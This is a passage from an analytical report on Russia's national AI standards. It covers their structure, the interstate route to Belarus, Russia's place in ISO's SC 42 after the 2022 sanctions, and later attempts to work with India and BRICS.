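In 2021, Garbuk and Anton Shalaev, who was head of Rosstandart by 2025, published a plan for organising Russia's AI standards. Their paper, *Перспективная структура национальных стандартов в области искусственного интеллекта* ("Prospective structure of national standards in the field of artificial intelligence"), appeared in the journal *Стандарты и качество* ("Standards and Quality").

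By March 2024 the Russian standards had two main layers. A diagram in Ignatev's slides shows cross-sector standards for AI in general and sector standards for fields such as medicine. It also lists requirements for the hardware and software behind trusted systems, the data used to create them, and uniform procedures to assess their quality.

For airport X-ray software, a cross-sector standard could set rules for choosing test images and reporting errors. A sector standard could then specify which prohibited items the images should contain. This division saves work because a standard on lung scans can use the same general rules.

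In his 2019 slides, Garbuk had described American AI standards as either "horizontal", for all sectors, or "vertical", for a single one, so the idea of two layers was not originally Russian. He also noted that private organisations wrote most American standards by consensus, while federal agencies set requirements and encouraged the use of standards in public procurement.

Russia relied much more on public money. Of the 54 draft national standards that TC 164 reported for 2022, the federal budget paid for 46, according to the Institute of the Information Society. Organisations including Yandex and HSE paid for the other eight. The budget-funded drafts fell into three groups:

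| Kind of draft | Number | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality measurement, with test data sets | 22 | 48% |
| Other original texts | 17 | 37% |
| Based on international standards | 7 | 15% |

Russian institutions therefore wrote about 85% of these drafts themselves, assuming none of the quality measurement texts came from abroad. The share is a poor measure of importance, because one adopted vocabulary can affect dozens of other standards, while a test for one kind of medical image affects few.

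The 22 measurement drafts fit Garbuk's belief that testers should judge a system by its results on a particular task. They are better evidence of his influence than anything in SC 42, though others in TC 164 may have wanted the same thing.

Garbuk's comparison with a human operator was less successful, at least in medicine. Krylov complained that the drafts he had read largely lacked a method for comparing AI with people. In his example, the average doctor diagnoses cancer correctly about 75% of the time, doctors at elite clinics 97%, and an AI system 85%. The system would pass Garbuk's test against the average doctor but fail it against doctors at elite clinics. A single threshold in a national standard therefore can't determine whether a hospital should buy the system, because that depends on which doctors it would replace.

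In an interview reported in TASS's *Russia among world leaders in standardization of AI technologies*, Shalaev explained the Russian emphasis on testing by saying that other countries had standardised "the technologies themselves", while Russia had turned to verifying, testing and evaluating them for specific uses. The 2022 figures support his description of Russia, but his description of other countries is too simple, since the American sector standards in Garbuk's slides also measure AI systems against a threshold.

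Russia follows SC 42 for more practical reasons. According to the institute's summary of GOST R 72515, shared terms help suppliers, customers, auditors and regulators understand each other, and provide a basis for compatible standards. Ignatev also wanted Russia to have more authority in international standardisation, which would be hard to achieve if it ignored the resulting standards.

As of March 2024, Ignatev counted 76 TC 164 documents, made up of 43 GOST R and 33 PNST. More than 40 of them were sector standards, including 11 in clinical medicine, 10 in education, 8 in transport and 7 in remote sensing of the Earth. The institute had put the national total at 68 at the end of 2022.

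In June 2025 Shalaev said that Russia had adopted about 150 AI standards, almost twice the figure Ignatev gave fifteen months earlier. Some of the increase came from a series of new standards that Rosstandart issued in late 2024, including the vocabulary. But the two counts may not cover the same documents. Shalaev could have included standards from other committees, and TASS does not say how he treated preliminary standards, some of which may have expired or become permanent.

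It is also not always clear what counts as an AI standard. www1.ru's *A GOST for AI Systems in Healthcare Has Been Developed in Russia* (2026) describes GOST R 72484-2025 as a standard for AI systems, but also says it defines the basic terms of digitalisation in health care. Counting a few dozen such documents would change the total considerably.

### MTK 566 and Belarus

Russian standards can reach other countries through MTK 566, Garbuk's interstate committee for the Commonwealth of Independent States. Interstate standards' numbers begin with "GOST" rather than "GOST R". For example, the cover of *GOST ISO/IEC 19896-1-2021*, an adopted interstate standard on the skills of security testers, names the Interstate Council for Standardization, Metrology and Certification and marks the text as identical to ISO's. Once the council adopts a standard, member countries can put it into force as their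 own.

This route is attractive to Belarus, which has little influence in SC 42. The Belarusian company Giprosvyaz follows the committee as an observer, so Belarus cannot vote on its drafts. But Belarus participates actively in MTK 566, according to Aleksandr Burak of the state standards committee. He said that Belarus would adopt 20 to 25 new AI standards by the end of 2026, taking account of international experience and the expertise of Russian colleagues.

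In Radio Belarus' *Belarus to introduce 20-25 new AI standards in 2026* (2026), Burak also said that the participants in the interstate work had largely finished standardising terms and definitions and were working on the assessment of AI quality. They were also preparing a life cycle standard based on an international document, which Burak did not name.

Russia already had its own version of SC 42's life cycle standard, GOST R 71539, which refers to the Russian vocabulary. If MTK 566 started from that version, Belarus would receive SC 42's text with Russia's changes. If the committee started from ISO's original, Russia's influence would depend on the discussions in MTK 566. Burak's remarks are consistent with both. Either way, Russia has more say over what Belarus adopts than it has in SC 42, where it has one vote.

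Countries in the region can also adopt ISO texts directly. Azerbaijan's standards institute prepared a draft national version of SC 42's report on trustworthiness, a subject on which Russia had written its own standard. AZSTAND's *AZS ISO/IEC TR 24028:2024* (2024) attributes the draft to a grant from the Azerbaijan Science Foundation and a national technical committee, and marks it as identical to the international text.

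## What changed after February 2022

Russia stayed in ISO after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Russian experts worked on SC 42 drafts that year. Russia's clearest loss was in leadership, because ISO and IEC halted work that it led.

Sanctions could have ended Russia's membership and votes in SC 42, kept its experts out of meetings, cut off its access to documents, or stopped it from leading or hosting committees. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a country can keep its vote while its experts are unable to travel, or lose a committee chair and still have access to all drafts.

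### Guidance from ANSI and ISO

ANSI is the US member of ISO and runs SC 42's secretariat, so its reading of US sanctions mattered to every Russian expert on the committee. On 8 March 2022 it advised that Russians could still take part in international standards work if the process was open and the information was neither proprietary nor export-controlled. People on the US sanctions list might face further limits. It is unclear whether those limits affected Garbuk or any institution that sent experts to SC 42.

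Under this guidance, an American engineer could explain a general method for measuring error rates to a working group that included Russians. The guidance would not have covered sending one of them a company's unpublished test data. "Open" presumably meant that experts from any member country could join. A stricter reading would have ruled out most of SC 42's work, because its drafts are not public.

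ISO took a similar position two weeks later. In a letter to members on 22 March, Mujica (2022), ISO's Secretary-General, promised to maintain "an open and neutral platform for technical experts". He passed on ANSI's advice but said that each country or region had to assess the sanctions for itself. European Commission officials had indicated, though only informally, that ISO meetings could count as multilateral or regional meetings, which Europeans could attend even when Russian representatives were present.

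The German standards body, DIN (2022), had reported the same initial feedback on 18 March but warned that it could not give a legal assessment. A German engineer who joined an SC 42 call with Russians was therefore relying on an informal opinion. It is unclear whether the Commission ever issued the final statement Mujica was waiting for.

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers, suspended a member over sanctions in May 2022. But it kept its meetings open to participants from any country, except entities under sanctions, citing his ISO letter in its *Additional statement regarding sanctions relating to the situation in Ukraine* (2022).

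The US Department of Commerce issued a rule in September 2022 on releasing certain technologies in standards work. The rule applied to US participants generally and did not determine Russia's status in ISO. In *New Commerce Rule Supports U.S. Stakeholder Participation in International Standards Setting* (2022), ANSI welcomed it as a clarification and expansion that would let US companies take part in the full range of international standards activities.

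### Membership and votes

Anton Shalaev, the head of Rosstandart, led a delegation to ISO's General Assembly in Abu Dhabi that same month. He said that Russia was still a full member of ISO and IEC, with complete access to their standards. Its experts could connect to the two organisations' databases online and help develop standards, and Russia kept its rights to chair committees and run secretariats, according to the Russian Standardization Institute (2022).

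The evidence on membership supports him. The Russian Standardization Institute's *Development of international cooperation during the ISO General Assembly* (2022) reports that the delegation held a series of bilateral meetings with other countries' national bodies in Abu Dhabi. ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, still listed Russia among 27 P-members for its November 2025 plenary in Chengdu, China. Iran was also on the list, so sanctions against a country evidently don't end its membership automatically.

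In 2025, Russia also took part in ISO's conformity assessment committee, CASCO, with the right to vote, according to TC 079, the Russian mirror committee. SC 42 reports that it agreed in October 2024 to set up a joint working group with CASCO to develop a framework for schemes that check whether AI systems meet requirements. Garbuk has wanted certificates for AI systems since 2019, and CASCO could give Russia a second way, besides SC 42, to take part in that work.

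Russia was probably still a P-member of SC 42 in 2025 and 2026, but no dated list of members from those years is available to confirm it. It was a P-member before the war, it kept its place in the parent committee, JTC 1, and its mirror committee remains active. Membership of JTC 1 is not proof of membership of SC 42, because countries join each subcommittee separately. Belarus, for example, was a P-member of JTC 1 in November 2025, but its representative follows SC 42 only as an observer.

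### Attendance and documents

The invasion made little immediate difference to attendance at SC 42's plenaries because the committee was still meeting online. It kept an online option when it returned to meeting in person. About 250 people attended each plenary, half in person and half online, according to SC 42's 2024 business plan. A Russian expert who could not travel to Berlin or Versailles could in principle still follow the discussion and speak.

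Experts who attend online are still at a disadvantage, because they miss the conversations over coffee in which delegates often settle disputed wording. SC 42's first four in-person plenaries after the pandemic were all held in countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia, and it is unclear whether any Russians travelled to them. Russian delegates did travel to China for the JTC 1 plenary in Chengdu, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

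The best evidence that Russians kept working after the invasion is the figure of 23 SC 42 drafts in 2022. This fits Shalaev's account, but it includes the eight weeks before the invasion and does not show how much work took place afterwards. In June 2024 a Russian expert was still reporting to TC 164 on the progress of SC 42's data quality series, which suggests that Russians still had access to the drafts.

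SC 42's published standards also kept reaching Russia. DIN, the German standards body, stopped selling and licensing standards to the country in March 2022 because of European sanctions, but Russian institutions translated two SC 42 standards that ISO published in 2025 and turned them into national standards. Rosstandart is a member of ISO, so it presumably did not need to buy them from DIN.

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) ordered the certification bodies it accredits to halt all work under that accreditation in Russia and Belarus from 18 March 2022, according to ANAB (2022). ANSI was meanwhile telling Americans that they could write standards with Russians. As long as the order stands, an engineer at a Moscow software company could help revise SC 42's management system standard, but the company could not get an ANAB-accredited certificate for complying with it.

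### Leading and hosting

Shalaev's account omits important restrictions on Russian-led work. According to DIN, by 18 March 2022 ISO had postponed all technical meetings under Russian leadership until further notice, with Rosstandart's agreement. The Australian trade magazine Pump Industry reported that IEC went further and suspended the activities of technical committees where Russia was leading the work.

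Shalaev may still have been right that Russia kept its rights. A Russian could remain chair of a committee on paper while ISO postponed the committee's meetings, but would have had little to do. ISO may also have relaxed the measure by September, though it has not publicly announced doing so.

His other evidence of Russian leadership was that in 2021 ISO and IEC had adopted four standards developed on Russia's initiative, the first time this had happened since the Soviet period. Those adoptions came before the invasion, so they do not show what Russia could do after it. He also said that the number of drafts under Russian guidance was growing, but gave no figure.

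The restrictions had little immediate effect on Russia's position in SC 42, where it led no group or project and the Moscow plenary had already fallen through. Russia may have lost the chance to gain leading posts later. SC 42's 2024 plan still lists no Russian officers, but sanctions may not be the reason. The plan describes the committee's main challenges at length, from training new editors to coordinating with European standards bodies, and doesn't mention the war or sanctions.

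Governments took a harder line at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that also sets technical standards. On the day of Mujica's letter, the EU's digital chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that the US and the EU had worked together to stop Russians from leading ITU sub-committees, according to Newman (2022), in *US, EU prevent Russians from heading ITU sub-committees on international standards*. Even there, the reported aim was to deny Russians leadership posts rather than exclude them altogether.

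### The dispute over exclusion

Karen Batt, head of international work at Australia's ISO member, Standards Australia, publicly urged ISO and IEC to take a stronger position condemning the violence and to support global efforts to make Russia stop. She did not call for Russia's expulsion. Standards Australia continued to support Australians who contributed to international standards, and said it respected the decision of anyone who refused to take part in committee work involving Russian institutions.

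DIN announced that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had suspended their cooperation agreement with Rosstandart. They had also ended pilot projects with the interstate council to which MTK 566, Garbuk's other committee, belongs. In the same statement, DIN condemned the invasion and told European experts that they could still attend ISO meetings with Russians.

The argument for going further and excluding Rosstandart is that it is a government agency, so its seat in ISO gives the Russian state a vote and a place among its peers. In Abu Dhabi, Shalaev cited that membership as evidence that Russia's position was intact. Exclusion would also deny Russian developers early access to drafts, which can be an advantage because SC 42 allows more than two years to write a standard such as its guidance on human oversight.

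Excluding Russia would not keep the finished standards from it, because anyone can buy them and a third country could easily pass them on. Exclusion also would not change many votes in a committee of SC 42's size. But it could give Russia a reason to write more of its own standards, which would make it harder for foreign companies to compare Russian AI systems with others.

Mujica made a broader case for openness. He described international standards as a driver of economic and social growth, and wanted ISO to uphold "collaboration across borders as a driver for peace". The first point is reasonable, since a standard is more useful when more countries follow it. The second is hard to defend, since Russia invaded Ukraine despite having belonged to ISO since 1947, counting the Soviet period.

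The practical case for keeping Russian experts in SC 42 seems stronger than the case for removing them, at least while the committee works on general methods that it will publish anyway. The symbolic case for exclusion is harder to weigh because it depends on how much the Russian government values the country's standing in technical bodies.

Garbuk has made no known public statement on either side. TC 164 met under his chairmanship on 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion, but the Institute of the Information Society reported only domestic business. In December 2022 he gave the committee a talk on its main results, tasks and "problem issues". The Russian Standardization Institute did not identify the problems, or mention ISO or sanctions, in its account of the meeting.

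### India, BRICS and the metrology proposal

After the invasion, TC 164 also looked for partners outside SC 42. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with RUSSOFT, an association of Russian software developers, and the Chamber for Indo Russo Technology Collaboration. The three later published white papers on how to check that AI systems in health care and agriculture meet requirements. The papers list the tasks AI performs in each industry, the products sold in Russia and India, and the relevant standards, according to HSE University, where Garbuk was then director for research projects. The papers also set out a shared approach to ethics.

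The partners planned a pilot experiment next. They also planned to develop quality measures and requirements for particular applications, including a comparison with a human operator, the test Garbuk had proposed in 2019. They expected this to lead to shared Russian and Indian documents on testing, and later to a joint laboratory. Garbuk again argued that standard tests could overcome barriers to using AI in high-stakes work. He did not mention sanctions.

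Russia and India could in theory use the common documents to bypass SC 42. A Russian company might test software for detecting crop disease once and sell it in both countries, whatever SC 42 decided. But the partners also planned to take their test methods to ISO, IEC and the ITU. The Indian partner was a chamber, not the Bureau of Indian Standards, which holds India's vote. India has its own editors in SC 42, so it has little reason to give up the committee for a bilateral arrangement with Russia.

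BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, offers Russia a wider audience. The heads of the members' national standards bodies met in person for the first time in Moscow in September 2024, on Russia's initiative. A video workshop followed in November, with delegations from Brazil, India, South Africa and China among others, according to the Russian Standardization Institute (2024). The workshop covered how to organise work on national standards, so it hardly competed with ISO.

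Rosstandart has since used BRICS to seek support inside ISO. In May 2026 it proposed an international standard on the use of AI in metrology, the science of measurement, to an ISO subcommittee. In July it presented the idea to the heads of the BRICS standards bodies, as the news agency Prime reported in *Росстандарт выступил с инициативой по ИИ в метрологии* (2026). The proposal draws on Russian national standards. If ISO adopts it, Russian texts will shape an international standard, whereas in AI international standards usually shape Russian ones.

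Prime does not name the subcommittee. It may not have been SC 42, which held its spring plenaries in April in 2023 and 2024 and scheduled the next for April 2025. The proposal is also about using AI to measure other things, while most of Garbuk's work is about measuring AI. Shalaev's example was software that predicts a factory's pollution from its past emissions and operating conditions, as Poloskova reports in *Росстандарт предложил создать международный стандарт ИИ-технологий в метрологии* (2026).

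The two subjects overlap in practice, because someone has to test whether such software still works when a factory changes fuel. The Russian Standardization Institute had also already suggested work on AI in measuring instruments at TC 164's December 2022 meeting. But neither report of the 2026 proposal mentions Garbuk or TC 164, so there is no sign that he was behind it.

Shalaev said that BRICS countries were interested in supporting the proposal, but their votes alone are unlikely to be enough. He said an initiative succeeds if a certain share of countries vote for it and no objections remain unresolved. Only six of the 27 P-members (22%) on JTC 1's November 2025 list belong to BRICS, and the proportion may be similar in the relevant subcommittee.

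BRICS members also do not always vote together. At SC 42's October 2024 plenary, Brazil abstained on all six requests to open a ballot on a new project, although three of the projects had Indian editors and one had a Chinese editor. Rosstandart would therefore need support from well beyond BRICS, probably including countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia. Rosstandart expected the result by the end of 2026.

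In July 2026, Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, giving Russia one more forum. The organisation's aims, which are limited to civilian uses, include making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to ComNews's *Россия вошла в число учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Its work on compatibility could one day overlap with SC 42's, but the announcement contains no plan for the organisation to write standards.
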